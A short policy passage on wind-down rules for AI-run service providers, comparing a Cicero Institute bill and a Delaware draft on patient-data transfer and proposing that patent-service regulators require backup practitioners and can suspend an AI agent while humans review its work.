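The Cicero Institute's bill would require each company to plan for closing by naming an organization to take over its patient data and setting aside enough money for the transfer, which would have to happen within 72 hours. This would preserve patients' records but would not find the patients new doctors. Delaware's draft comes closer to doing that, because applicants would have to explain how they would fulfill their obligations or transfer them to someone else.

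A regulator of patent services could require operators to have standing contracts with enough patent practitioners to take over urgent cases. It could test the contracts once a year by making each operator hand over a few hundred cases. If a problem was serious but not urgent, the regulator could bar the AI agent from taking new clients while patent practitioners checked all its work for existing clients.
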